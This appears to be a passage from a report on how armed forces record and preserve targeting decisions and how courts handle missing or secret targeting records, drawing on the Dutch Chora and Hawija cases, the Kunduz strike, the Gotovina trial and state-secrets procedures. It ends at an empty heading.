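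A British case looks more serious. The Royal Military Police were investigating killings by special forces in Afghanistan during night raids, not air strikes. In 2022 the BBC's *Panorama* reported that staff at special forces headquarters had permanently deleted an unknown quantity of data from a server shortly before the police arrived to examine it. The timing makes this more suspicious than routine deletion, but it does not show what the data contained. Investigators who do not know what is missing cannot easily replace it from other sources.

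Senior officials can also discuss strikes in messages set to delete themselves. In March 2025 American officials discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. They had set some of the messages to disappear after one week, and later after four. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the times of the attacks. Mike Waltz, then national security adviser, wrote afterwards that the force had identified a missile commander entering his girlfriend's building, which had since collapsed. An investigator would want this message because it shows that officials knew the target was in someone's home. The public knows of it only because Waltz had added the editor of *The Atlantic* to the group by mistake. When the Pentagon's inspector general investigated later that year, he had to rely partly on the magazine's copy.

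### Duties to record and preserve

No treaty on the conduct of war expressly requires an attacker to write down why it chose a target. States must investigate suspected war crimes, and Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches. Both duties would be hard to meet without records. More detailed duties come from several other sources, which differ in legal force.

| Source | Whom it binds | What it asks for |
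|---|---|---|
| Geneva Academy and Red Cross guidelines, 2019 | Nobody; they advise states and armed forces | Record operations and secure evidence after an incident |
| Pentagon instruction 3000.17, 2023 | Staff of the US defence department | Archive civilian-harm assessments and, as far as practicable, accurate data on operations |
| US Federal Records Act | American federal agencies, including the armed forces | Keep records of official business; destroy them only under approved schedules |
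| Dutch Archives Act | Dutch public bodies | Keep official information for fixed periods and document its destruction |
| International Court of Justice order, January 2024 | Israel | Preserve evidence related to allegations of genocide in Gaza |

The 2019 guidelines come from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, a research institute for the law of war and human rights. They cover every stage of an investigation, starting with the first report of an incident. The guidelines are not legally binding, but states must still follow any existing legal duties they restate, such as the duty to investigate war crimes.

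The Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm governs American assessments, but it is an order to the department's own staff. A commander who disregards it can face consequences inside the department. Victims generally cannot enforce it in court, and a defense secretary can amend or cancel it without a vote in Congress.

The Federal Records Act is harder to change because Congress passed it. Officials who use a private messaging account for government business must copy the messages into an official system within 20 days. The inspector general found that Hegseth had not kept his Signal messages as the law requires. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered the agencies involved to preserve what remained of the Signal group's messages. Such an order can only protect messages that have not yet been deleted, and the CIA later told the court that nothing of substance was left on its director's phone.

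The International Court of Justice's order has the narrowest scope. South Africa had accused Israel of breaching the Genocide Convention in Gaza, and on 26 January 2024 the court voted 15 to 2 to order Israel to take effective measures to prevent the destruction and ensure the preservation of evidence related to the allegations. The order is legally binding on Israel, but the court cannot enforce it. It does not mention targeting records, but it could still cover a target folder or casualty estimate for a strike in Gaza, since either might help to show intent or its absence. It does not apply to other states or to Israel's operations elsewhere.

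National archive laws cover far more material, but Hawija shows that they achieve little if soldiers receive poor instructions. After the footage turned up, the minister asked the Dutch archive inspectorate to examine how the armed forces keep mission records. The inspectorate studied 49 internal instructions and delivered its first findings in June 2026. Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed's *Missiearchivering* concludes that the instructions do not ensure that mission archives are complete and accessible, and that many do not comply with the Archives Act.

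The most important error is that several instructions told staff to distinguish between information worth archiving and the rest. The Act covers all information that the ministry creates or receives in its work, including drafts, chat messages, video and data from weapon systems. One instruction excluded data altogether, and another required staff to archive only final documents. A soldier who followed these rules could discard a draft target folder or an analyst's message expressing doubt.

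The ministry's schedule requires it to keep records of decisions on missions, and of their preparation and execution, for at least 20 years. When staff destroy records after that, they must permanently keep a statement of what they destroyed and on what basis. An investigator can then tell whether a missing file was lawfully destroyed. Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed found that the ministry was breaking the law by not specifying which duties apply to national, NATO, EU and UN missions. The minister is also responsible for what Dutch personnel write or send while serving in an allied headquarters, but none of the instructions explained this. In a coalition campaign like the one in Iraq, those records could include much of the Dutch side of a target's approval.

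One policy paper allowed effectiveness to take priority over compliance when the Netherlands is defending its own or allied territory. It did not specify who could suspend the rules or describe the risk to the archives. A large war would produce the most strikes and probably the most civilian deaths, so this exception could leave investigators without records when they most need them.

The defence ministry accepted all the recommendations (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026). Over two and a half years it had already ordered three searches of its sites for stray mission records, which staff had to send to the central archive. It has made text documents searchable for four missions, including the campaign in Iraq, and is now working on video and sound. So far the inspectorate has checked only the written instructions. Its report on the information systems and the state of the older archives is due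 in the first half of 2027.

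## Who loses in court when a state cannot show why it chose a target?

In November 2022, the Hague District Court held the Dutch state liable for bombing a family compound at Chora, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, in June 2007 (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022). The state argued that its officers must have had intelligence that the Taliban were using the compound, but it lost because it could not produce a record of that intelligence. Dutch inspectors later began to study how the armed forces keep mission records.

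### The evidence on compound 4131

On 16 June 2007 a large Taliban force attacked Chora and pushed Dutch and Afghan units back to about four square kilometres around the district centre. The fighting eased at about 18:30. At about 20:00 the commander of the Dutch-led task force decided to hold the town, partly because he feared the Taliban would kill civilians loyal to the government. He asked for aircraft to attack targets his troops had identified earlier, including some that nobody could observe any longer.

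Early the next morning, F-16s dropped 28 guided bombs, 18 of them on six or seven walled residential compounds. Dutch troops had numbered almost every building in the valley, and the claimants lived in number 4131. The aircraft bombed it at 03:10, 03:32 and 03:43. Twelve days later, Dutch troops partly filled in a damage form that lists 18 reported deaths. Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024), a reconstruction from the court files, puts the number of deaths at 11 or more.

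The state relied on these items to show that the compound was a military objective:

| Evidence | Content | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Map snapshot and message log, about 07:00 on 16 June | A red diamond, the symbol for enemy units, near the compound; grenade fire on Dutch troops | Relevant, but about 20 hours old |
| Platoon commander's radio report, about noon | Fire from roughly the direction of the compound, about 300 metres away | Relevant, but about 15 hours old |
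| Log entry, shortly before 17:00 | Mortar fire from about 800 metres west of the compound | No weight |
| Air attack, about 17:30 | Suspected fighters in a riverbed about 400 metres to the east | No weight |
| Air controller's report after the mission | "Enemy firing position" in the compound, found "by own troops in front" | Pointed to the morning's sightings, not to new intelligence |

None of this showed that a fighter was inside the compound on the night of the bombing. The Taliban were moving past it towards the district centre, so shots from nearby could have come from a group that soon left. One claimant had told a local journalist that Taliban fighters were at the compound for a few minutes and wanted to shoot, but his cousin begged them not to because aircraft would bomb the houses. His statement helped the state by confirming that the Taliban had been there, but he also said they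 left before the first bomb fell.

The controller's report, which looks like the state's best evidence, is weaker than it appears. It contains the words "enemy firing position", and the controller had given a "positive identification" before each attack. In this procedure, though, a positive identification meant only that the pilot was aiming at the building on the list, not that anyone had made a new check on whether the building belonged there. The judges found no sign of such a check after noon.

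### How the state lost

The claimants wanted the court to shift the burden of proof to the state. The judges refused and kept the ordinary Dutch rule that claimants must prove their facts. But a defendant in a civil case must also answer the claim with reasons. If the answer is too vague, judges can accept the claimant's version without further proof.

The residents said that the Taliban had not operated from their home and that the commander had too little reason to believe otherwise. This was enough to require an answer. The force had bombed the compound deliberately, hours after the fighting had eased, so the judges expected a detailed one. The state had to give "as precise an insight as possible" into the commander's reasons, in the unofficial translation reproduced by Bamnios, in *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)*. (Readers of that translation should know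 that it calls the morning's events "too recent" to justify the bombing. The Dutch text has the opposite meaning, that they were not recent enough.)

At the first hearing, in March 2021, the state conceded that the shooting in the morning and at noon could not justify a bombing that night, and that the commander would have needed newer information. It argued that he probably had newer information about one or more Taliban leaders inside the compound, and that soldiers do not record every message. The court told the state that year to specify what information the attack was based on, according to a newspaper article listed in Nuhanovic Foundation's *Rechter vraagt meer onderzoek naar Nederlands bombardement op Afghaans dorp*.

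The state argued only that the intelligence must have existed, and could not link it to a particular hour. It did not plead secrecy, for example by arguing that the details would endanger informants. One witness, A.P. van Wijk, who had coordinated the task force's fire support, went further. He stated that new information had come in late on 16 June, and that nobody would have bombed the compound solely on information more than 12 hours old. Airwars found nothing in dozens of pages of logs to confirm his account. Mark Lattimer of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights told Airwars that the state's argument was circular because it treated the attack as proof that there had been grounds for it.

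The judges also rejected the passage of time as an excuse for the state. Dutch law allows five years to bring such a claim or give notice of it, and a letter on behalf of one resident had reached the state in February 2012, about four months before the deadline. The judges reasoned that from then on the state had to expect that it might need its records in court. The other residents gave notice only in 2017, but the court let their claims proceed because the facts and the state's evidence were identical. Without the 2012 letter, the whole case would probably have failed.

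The judges therefore had to assume that a reasonable commander would not have had enough information to treat the compound as a military objective. On that basis, the bombing breached the rule of distinction, and the state owed compensation. Neither side disputed that the force knew civilians lived there, and the state accepted that the force did not believe all of them had left. The Dutch had asked local officials to move people east of a line on the map, but the compound lay almost exactly on that line.

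### What the court did not decide

The judges had to assume that the commander lacked sufficient information, because the state had answered inadequately. They did not find this as a fact, nor did they find that the compound was a civilian object. They said they had not decided whether the bombing was a war crime, which a civil court has no power to do, and they saw no need to rule on proportionality or precautions. They rejected a separate claim that the Netherlands had breached a human-rights duty to investigate the deaths, because the Netherlands did not have jurisdiction over the area within the meaning of the European Convention on Human Rights.

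The residents had asked for the collateral damage estimate, the battle damage assessment, an unredacted log and other papers. The state handed over some of this material during the case, and the judges refused the rest because the residents no longer needed it to win. The families have a right to compensation but still do not know why their home was chosen.

Earlier inquiries had cleared the bombing. Investigators for the NATO commander in Afghanistan questioned only the use of artillery without direct observation and found that the air support had followed the rules. Their findings are compatible with the judgment, because investigators can find that a force followed its procedures without learning why a particular house was on the list.

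The state did not appeal, so no higher court has tested the reasoning. In an internal note of January 2023, Defensie, the Dutch defence ministry, advised the minister that it had given the court everything it had on the bombing. The ministry may well be right, but at about the same time it was wrongly telling the Hawija commission that the missing video no longer existed. According to Nuhanovic Foundation's *Chora plaintiffs vs The Dutch State*, the minister told parliament that the intelligence must have existed, and promised compensation and better support for recording decisions on future missions.

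### Should the gap count against the attacker?

The main reason to make the state prove its grounds for an attack is that it has access to the evidence. The residents could testify about who had been in their house, but not about what an officer had read or heard at midnight in a command post. If they had needed to prove that no intelligence existed, they would have lost however weak the grounds for the attack were. A court that assumed the attackers had good grounds would also reverse the legal presumption that a house is not in military use.

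Lattimer adds that if the judges had accepted that there must have been intelligence, armed forces would have had a motive to keep no records, because good records can cost a state money. In March 2026 the Dutch ministry apologised and offered compensation for a 2016 air strike on university housing in Mosul that killed seven civilians, according to *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*, by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represents the families. The pilots had received incorrect American intelligence. A state that had lost every record of that intelligence should not be better off than one that found it and admitted the error.

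Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law and former legal counsel at the Dutch defence ministry, makes the opposing case in *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022). He argues that the court placed a heavy burden on the state to record and preserve information during combat. How much soldiers can write down depends on the circumstances, and the judges did not explain which information they must record. According to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan*, some Dutch soldiers complained more broadly in the media that courts judge with hindsight and do not appreciate the pressure of battle.

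The objection about chaos is weaker at Chora than in many other battles, because seven hours passed between the decision to hold the town and the first bomb on the compound, and the force kept logs during that time. At 00:20 an officer noted that the force was targeting "2 qualas, 1 extra" (a quala is a walled compound). One more line, with the source and time of the new report, would have given the state something specific to tell the court. The judges accepted that someone had fired on the platoon at noon, although no log mentioned it, so a witness who could say who had reported the Taliban leader, and when, might have been enough without a log entry.

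The passage of 15 years doesn't fully explain the gap. The task force completed its after-action report, with logs attached, ten days after the bombing, and a further review followed in July 2007. If there was intelligence about a Taliban leader, the task force left it out of its report when the officers involved could still have supplied it. The intelligence may have been in another system that was later wiped, but then the state should at least have been able to name that system.

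The objection that the state is being held liable for poor filing is harder to dismiss. An officer may have received a sound report by radio that nobody wrote down, in which case the state is paying for a lawful attack. The court places this risk on the state rather than on the residents, who had no means of keeping the record. That seems fair in a case about money, but the finding that the force breached the rule of distinction is more serious than the evidence supports. Zwanenburg observes that the judges' analysis fits the duty to take precautions better, and that relying on that duty would have let them avoid the awkward passage on war crimes. A finding that the force had not checked the compound again in 15 hours would also have described the failure more accurately.

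The judges demanded precision because the bombing was planned and came after a lull. A pilot who returns fire within seconds would presumably have to give a much shorter explanation.

### Eritrea's bombs on Mekele

In 2004, an international claims commission that Eritrea and Ethiopia had set up after their war of 1998 to 2000 dealt with a similar gap. Ethiopia had brought a claim over air raids on the town of Mekele on 5 June 1998, when cluster bombs fell around a school and killed dozens of civilians. Eritrea replied that its pilots had been aiming at the airport, but offered little evidence about its targeting.

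The commissioners accepted that the airport was a lawful target. They were not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians, because it had good reason to use its few aircraft against the Ethiopian air force. They still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, because two out of three bomb runs had missed their target by a wide margin and Eritrea had not taken proper steps afterwards to prevent this from happening again.

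In both cases the attacker lost without a finding that it had intended to harm civilians. The commissioners, who required clear and convincing evidence, could infer carelessness from bombs that repeatedly landed far from the airport, and Eritrea did little to rebut that inference. At Chora the bombs hit exactly the building the force had chosen, so the Hague judges could not tell from the damage how carefully the force had chosen it. They had only the state's explanation to assess, and they went further than the commissioners in deciding the case on the weakness of that explanation.

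When a party destroys or withholds a document, courts in many countries can infer that the party was hiding something and that the contents would have hurt its case. Neither tribunal needed to draw that inference about the attacker. The Hague judges treated the residents' claim as unanswered, without assuming that the missing intelligence would have hurt the attacker's case.

### Criminal trials

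The same gap would normally help an officer on trial. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecutor at the International Criminal Court must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and judges may not place on the accused "any onus of rebuttal". The Dutch state lost the Chora case because it had to rebut the residents' claim and did not. An officer charged over the same bombing could say that a report of a Taliban leader had come in by radio, and if the logs contained nothing about it, the prosecutor might be unable to disprove it.

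Dutch prosecutors announced in June 2008 that the troops at Chora had acted within the law of war. The civil judgment fourteen years later doesn't show that the prosecutors were wrong. A criminal court can send a person to prison, so it gives the accused the benefit of missing evidence, while a civil court has to leave the loss with one side or the other. The accused does not benefit from every gap in the evidence, though. Destroying evidence is itself an offence under the Rome Statute, and if an officer deletes a log after learning of an investigation, the prosecutor can use the deletion to argue about the officer's state of mind.

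### The Hawija lawsuit

The Hague court is now hearing a case in which most of the important records belong to another country. Eleven Iraqis, including the mayor of Hawija, sued the Dutch state in February 2022 over the 2015 air strike on the car-bomb factory there, according to DutchNews.nl's *Judges want more information in Hawija bombing case* (2024). They accept that the building was a bomb factory, but argue that the state took an unacceptable risk of disproportionate harm to people living nearby. The dispute is therefore about what Dutch officers knew, or should have known, about secondary explosions and the nearby residents.

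Before the main hearing in October 2023, the court told the state to set out exactly what its officials, including the officer with the power to refuse a strike, had known about the risk of secondary explosions. The state also had to say where confidentiality prevented it from answering, according to *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* by the Nuhanovic Foundation, which helps to fund the claimants.

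At the hearing, the state said that analysts had carefully studied people's daily movements in the area, and that the collateral damage estimate had shown only a small risk to one neighbouring building. It said it could not provide the target package or the estimates for earlier, similar strikes because most of this was classified American information. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that supports the claimants' demands, summarises these arguments in *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*.

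The judges were not satisfied, and on 17 January 2024 they ordered the state to explain itself further and to provide documents supporting its claim that the military could not have known the bombing would hit civilians. Different judges were to decide whether the state had valid reasons to withhold any of the documents.

Some papers the state has filed have already caused it difficulty. Members of parliament, in questions to the government, cited a newspaper report that the Dutch had studied the effects of earlier attacks on bomb factories less systematically than senior officers had suggested (Tweede Kamer (2023)). The Sorgdrager commission later found that nobody had run computer simulations or commissioned expert analysis of the risk of secondary explosions. If that is right, the state cannot fill this part of the gap by persuading the Americans to release more files, because the analysis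 was never done.

The case was still pending in May 2026, when Defensie's *Nota Toelichting BOOS-uitzending over Hawija, april 2026* (2026) advised the minister that a ruling might lead to individual compensation. The ministry denies liability, arguing that the factory was a legitimate target, and in late June it was still refusing to pay individual victims voluntarily, as Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reported.

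Ministers have also used missing records as a reason not to pay. In the Tweede Kamer's debate transcript *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*, a member of parliament said a former defence minister had claimed that no government system recorded who suffered which damage. The member replied that an Iraqi compensation office and a local aid organisation had such files, and that the ministry had never asked for them. Under the standard the court applied in the Chora case, a party that has not looked for evidence would struggle to rely on its absence.

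Chora does not settle how the Hawija case should end. The Chora judges held the state's failure to plead secrecy against it, so they did not have to decide what happens when a state does plead secrecy. If their reasoning applies to an ally's classified files, a country that bombs on such intelligence risks being unable to defend the strike in court. PAX concludes that the Netherlands should insist on full access to the information behind every target, though a small coalition member may not be able to get it. If the state may instead withhold the American material, the court may have to judge the strike without knowing everything the planners knew.

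## How do courts obtain and read secret targeting records?

The Dutch state says it cannot give the Hague court the American target package for Hawija. German judges had more evidence when Afghan families sued over a September 2009 air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz. They obtained radio recordings and infrared video from the American jets that dropped the bombs. They then had to decide what a colonel watching that video could have known about the people on the ground.

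### Two tankers on a sandbank

On 3 September 2009 Taliban fighters hijacked the tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German-led base, and the Taliban called in villagers to help siphon off the fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, the base commander, feared that the Taliban would turn the tankers into bombs. A surveillance aircraft found them at about 00:15 but had to leave half an hour later. NATO's headquarters in Kabul would send a replacement only for troops in contact with the enemy, so Klein declared that his troops were in contact, although there was no fighting.

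Two American F-15s arrived at about 01:10. Before the attack, Klein had a captain check with an informant at least seven times, and each time the informant said that only insurgents were at the tankers. The pilots suggested flying low to scatter the crowd. Klein refused, and at 01:49 the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs. The dead included two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight. Nobody has established the full death toll. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), Germany paid 5,000 dollars each for 91 dead and 11 injured people.

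Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Klein and his air controller in March 2010 and closed it five weeks later. To convict Klein of a war crime, they would have had to prove that he was certain the strike would cause disproportionate civilian harm. They had 164 folders from the defence ministry and the armed forces, and questioned the four men who had been in the command post. The redacted decision to close the case, the Generalbundesanwalt's *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010), shows what prosecutors could establish from each kind of evidence.

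| Evidence | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared video, about half an hour | Two stationary tankers, and people moving between them and the river banks | Who the people were |
| Radio traffic with the pilots | What the air controller told the pilots, and which options they discussed | What the informant had said |
| The captain's notes and a log from the command post | That the informant had ruled out civilians | That the informant was right |
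| Testimony of the four men | What they said they had believed | Whether they remembered it accurately |

The prosecutors counted 30 to 50 people in footage from just before the bombs fell. They could study still frames, which nobody in the command post had been able to do, but they could not make out any children. Klein had seen no weapons on the screen. The crew of the first aircraft had reported rifles and rocket launchers but could not tell whether everyone was armed.

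The decision gives a lot of weight to the match between the video and the informant's reports. The informant had described the stuck tankers, the smaller vehicles beside them and the people draining fuel, all of which appeared in the video. This was good evidence that the informant could see the sandbank or was in touch with someone who could. It was much weaker evidence of who the people were, because villagers collecting petrol would have looked the same. About ten minutes after the strike, the informant reported some 70 dead and no civilians among them, which was wrong. That report came too late to affect Klein's decision to strike, but it is a reason to doubt the earlier ones.

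The prosecutors did not question the pilots. They reasoned that the Taliban dressed like civilians, and that even if the pilots had better images, only Klein's knowledge mattered. That reasoning makes sense in a criminal case against Klein, but it leaves open whether the force as a whole took feasible precautions, since a pilot with a clearer picture could have passed on what it showed.

They also concluded that several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate to the military advantage. A German parliamentary inquiry disagreed in 2011. It found that Klein had broken some of NATO's rules of engagement and that the strike should not have been ordered, though it considered his decision understandable.

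### The video in court

Hanan and a woman who had lost her husband also sued the German state for compensation. In April 2013 the regional court in Bonn gave the government a month to release the jets' video and called for the radio recordings, according to DW's *Court to hear Kunduz lawsuit* (2013). The judges watched the video on 30 October, RFE/RL reported. The claimants' lawyers complained that the recordings had arrived unedited, untranslated and partly in the wrong order, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2014), which strongly opposed the later ruling. Unedited recordings are the best evidence, but claimants need to match the radio recordings to the video to work out what was on screen when a pilot asked a question.

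DW's *Court rejects Kunduz claim* (2013) reported that the court rejected the claim in December, finding "no culpable official misconduct" by Klein. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the judges thought the footage showed only indistinct points, with no indication of anyone's size, age or weapons.

That finding supports Klein's claim that he did not see children, but it also means the video did not identify anyone as a fighter. The belief that no civilians were present therefore rested mainly on one informant and on assumptions about the place and time. Prosecutors had reasoned that civilians would stay at home at night during Ramadan, whereas Hanan argued that Ramadan was why many were outside. Wilke (2019) objects in *High Altitude Legality* that the Bonn court allowed the commander to assume the people were combatants, even though it agreed that civilians could not be recognised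 on the video. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are.

*Undoing the Legal Capacities of a Military Object* (2018) draws on field notes from the Bonn proceedings. Lawyers, judges and expert witnesses kept asking what a "military viewer" would make of the images, and during the hearing they avoided the words "combatant" and "civilian". The reasonable commander test requires judges to view the images as an officer would, but judges who learn to read them only from soldiers have little basis for finding a soldier's reading unreasonable.

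An appeal court in Cologne upheld the ruling in April 2015, according to the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* (2015). In October 2016 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed a further appeal. It held that German law on state liability does not cover combat abroad, so even a proven breach would not have brought the families compensation. It also found that Klein had taken all feasible steps to check the target, citing at least 20 minutes of continuous observation and the seven checks with the informant. Wedel's *Afghanistan, Bombing of a Civilian Truck* translates extracts from the Federal Court's judgment into English.

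The radio record showed, as the video could not, that Klein had meant to hit the people around the tankers as well as the tankers themselves. The claimants had argued that he meant to destroy only the tankers, but the air controller told the pilots that the vehicles "and the several individuals around are our target". The message is time-coded 20:48, which is 01:18 in Afghanistan if the clock was set to universal time, half an hour before the bombs fell. Germany could therefore show what its officers had intended at the time, which the Dutch state could not do for the compound at Chora.

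### Hanan v. Germany

Hanan also challenged the decision not to prosecute. His lawyer got access to the unclassified parts of the file in September 2010, almost five months after prosecutors closed the case. The Düsseldorf appeal court then rejected his request to force a prosecution, partly because he had not discussed the radio record and the video thoroughly enough. It also complained that his submission did not make clear which evidence he had been able to see.

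In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths, and held unanimously that its investigation had been effective. Klein had taken part in some of the first interviews, and the judges said he should not have. But they saw no realistic risk that he had contaminated the decisive evidence, because investigators had immediately secured the radio recordings and thermal images, which "could not be tampered with".

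The judges were right to value the recordings, which corroborated what the command post told the pilots and what was on the screen. But the recordings did not cover the whole decision. Only the captain had been present when the informant's messages came through, so the evidence that the informant had ruled out the presence of civilians depended on the captain's notes and testimony.

The court also accepted that families need not see classified military information and found that the parliamentary inquiry had provided a high level of public scrutiny. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported Hanan, welcomed the duty to investigate but called the outcome disappointing (ECCHR, *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility in the Kunduz airstrike*, 2021).

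### Gotovina and the missing artillery records

At Kunduz, nobody disputed where the bombs landed or who ordered them. In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to infer what the gunners had aimed at from where the shells landed.

In August 1995 Croatia recaptured the Krajina, a region held by rebel Serbs, in an offensive called Operation Storm. Prosecutors accused the Croatian general Ante Gotovina of shelling Knin and other towns indiscriminately to drive out Serb civilians. Their evidence included a transcript of a planning meeting at which he told President Franjo Tuđman that his forces could destroy Knin within hours if ordered, and his order of 2 August to put Knin and several other towns under artillery fire. The prosecution took the order to mean attacking whole towns. Gotovina's artillery chief testified that it meant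 selected military targets inside them, and the army did have lists of such targets.

Firing logs could have shown which reading the gunners had followed. A complete log gives the time, the gun, the coordinates and the number of shells. Prosecutors spent years trying to get the missing artillery documents from Croatia, and in June 2008 they asked the tribunal for a binding order. The judges first told Croatia to search harder. Croatia handed over some documents and set up a task force to look for the rest. The dispute held up its negotiations to join the European Union. In July 2010 the judges refused the order because it was still uncertain whether Croatia had the documents.

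Without the logs, the trial judges identified military targets in each town and looked at how far from them the shells had landed. They treated an impact within 200 metres of a target as evidence that the gunners had aimed at it, and an impact further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Most shells had landed within 200 metres, but the judges concluded that the others had not landed further away by accident. They used that conclusion to interpret the order of 2 August, and in April 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

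A shell that lands 250 metres from a barracks may have missed because the gun was inaccurate, or the crew may have been aiming at a military truck on the road or at houses. A log with the barracks' coordinates would point to inaccuracy, while one with the coordinates of a housing block would be strong evidence of a crime. The 200-metre rule made no allowance for inaccuracy beyond that distance. It would also have wrongly counted a shell aimed at a house beside the barracks as lawful.

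The appeals judges rejected the rule in November 2012. No evidence at the trial supported a margin of 200 metres, and the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at it. They had applied the same margin to different weapons firing from different distances, although experts had testified that range, wind and air temperature affect accuracy. A majority also held that the evidence did not rule out fire at moving military targets, which would not have appeared on a list made beforehand.

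The appeals chamber then acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. The majority thought the remaining evidence could not support a conviction without the margin. The dissenting judges, Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar, objected that a mistake about the margin did not invalidate the order, the transcript or the impacts far from any known target. Their objection has force, since a wider margin would still have left some shells unexplained. But the trial judges had used the impacts to interpret the ambiguous order, so the order could not easily replace the impacts as proof.

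An investigator who has only craters needs tested accuracy figures for the weapon and range, and evidence of what else was nearby when it fired. Repeated fire at one residential area, far from any possible target, could still prove intent. The missing logs could not fairly count against Gotovina, because the archives belonged to Croatia, not to him.

### State secrets in American courts

The US government can keep evidence out of a civil case by claiming the state-secrets privilege. The head of the department concerned must make the claim after personally considering it, and a judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If there is, the evidence stays out, however badly the claimant needs it. The case may continue without that evidence, but judges dismiss the case if nobody can argue it without revealing secrets.

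The Supreme Court set out these rules in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a military aircraft had asked for the Air Force's accident report. The court upheld the government's refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board. Relatives tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that the government had not committed fraud.

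In 2017 two journalists, Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued because they believed they were on an American list of people to kill. In 2018 the judge in *Zaidan v. Trump* dismissed Zaidan's claim because he had not plausibly shown that he was on the list. Kareem, an American citizen, said that five strikes in Syria had narrowly missed him, and the judge let his claim proceed. The government then invoked the state-secrets privilege, and in 2019 the judge dismissed Kareem's claim too. An appeals court ended the case in 2021 because Kareem had not plausibly alleged that the United States was targeting him. The obvious evidence for this was the target list, but the government would not confirm or deny what it contained.

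Other suits fail before a judge considers any records. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed a claim by relatives of two men killed in a 2012 drone strike in Yemen. It held that the decision to strike was a political question, meaning one the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

The Freedom of Information Act avoids some of these obstacles because a requester does not have to prove injury. An agency can withhold properly classified material, but the requester can sue and the judge can inspect the documents in private. In 2014 an appeals court ordered the release of a legal memo on the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen. Much of the intelligence was redacted, but the government could no longer keep the memo's reasoning secret because officials had already described it in public.

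Freedom of information suits produced the *New York Times*'s collection of civilian casualty assessments and records on the Kabul strike. These suits have given outsiders more of the military's own records than compensation claims have. But the judge decides only whether the government must release a document, not whether the strike was lawful. A requester may also wait years for a report like the one on Minab, which the Pentagon has withheld.

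### Closed hearings in Britain

Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a British judge in a civil case can read secret evidence that the claimant never sees. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the claimant's interests in the closed part of the hearing. After reading the material, the advocate generally cannot discuss it with the claimant. This makes it hard to answer a secret allegation that, for example, a building was a weapons store, because the claimant who knew the building does not learn of the allegation.

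English courts used closed evidence when the Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged British arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The defence ministry kept a database of alleged violations by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen and had some access to the coalition's own strike records. In 2017 the High Court dismissed the challenge, relying partly on evidence heard in private. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2019 because the government had not tried to decide whether past strikes had broken the law. The government then reviewed the strikes and resumed granting licences, and a second challenge failed in 2023.

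The case concerned export licences, not compensation for a strike, but it shows a strength and a weakness of the procedure. Judges could consider information that an American court might have excluded, and they still found a serious flaw in how the government had used it. But outsiders cannot check whether the closed evidence justified the first and third rulings.

Inquiries can also examine evidence in private. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined intelligence on Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State whom an RAF drone killed in Syria in 2015. It agreed that he had posed a serious threat, but complained that the government had withheld important documents submitted to ministers. In 2022, a statutory inquiry began into special forces night raids in Afghanistan. It has stronger powers than the committee because it can compel witnesses and documents. It hears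 much of the sensitive evidence in private and publishes summaries or redacted transcripts.

### The International Criminal Court

Article 72 of the Rome Statute covers information that a state believes would harm its national security if disclosed. The state and the court must first look for a compromise, such as a summary, a redacted copy, another source or a private hearing. If the state still refuses and the judges think it is breaching its duty to cooperate, the judges can refer the matter to the court's member states or, in some cases, to the UN Security Council. The judges can also draw an inference about "the existence or non-existence of a fact".

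In 1997, appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled in the case against Tihomir Blaškić, a Croatian general, that a state could not withhold documents simply by citing national security. The dispute in the case against Gotovina, another Croatian general, showed the practical limit of that power, since a court cannot obtain a log that nobody can find. The International Criminal Court has the further problem that non-members, such as the United States, generally have no duty to cooperate with it.

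Any inference a court draws from a state's refusal to disclose records also has to be fair to the accused. If a government withholds a target folder, an officer on trial may have had no say in that decision, and the folder might contain evidence that would clear him. Judges therefore have better reason to draw an inference in the officer's favour than against him.

Prosecutors can create the same difficulty by accepting documents on condition that they stay confidential. In 2008 the court halted its first trial, that of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because the prosecution had more than 200 documents that might have helped him but could not show them to the defence. Most came from the United Nations. The trial went ahead after the providers agreed to let the judges see the documents.

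### Which parts need to stay secret?

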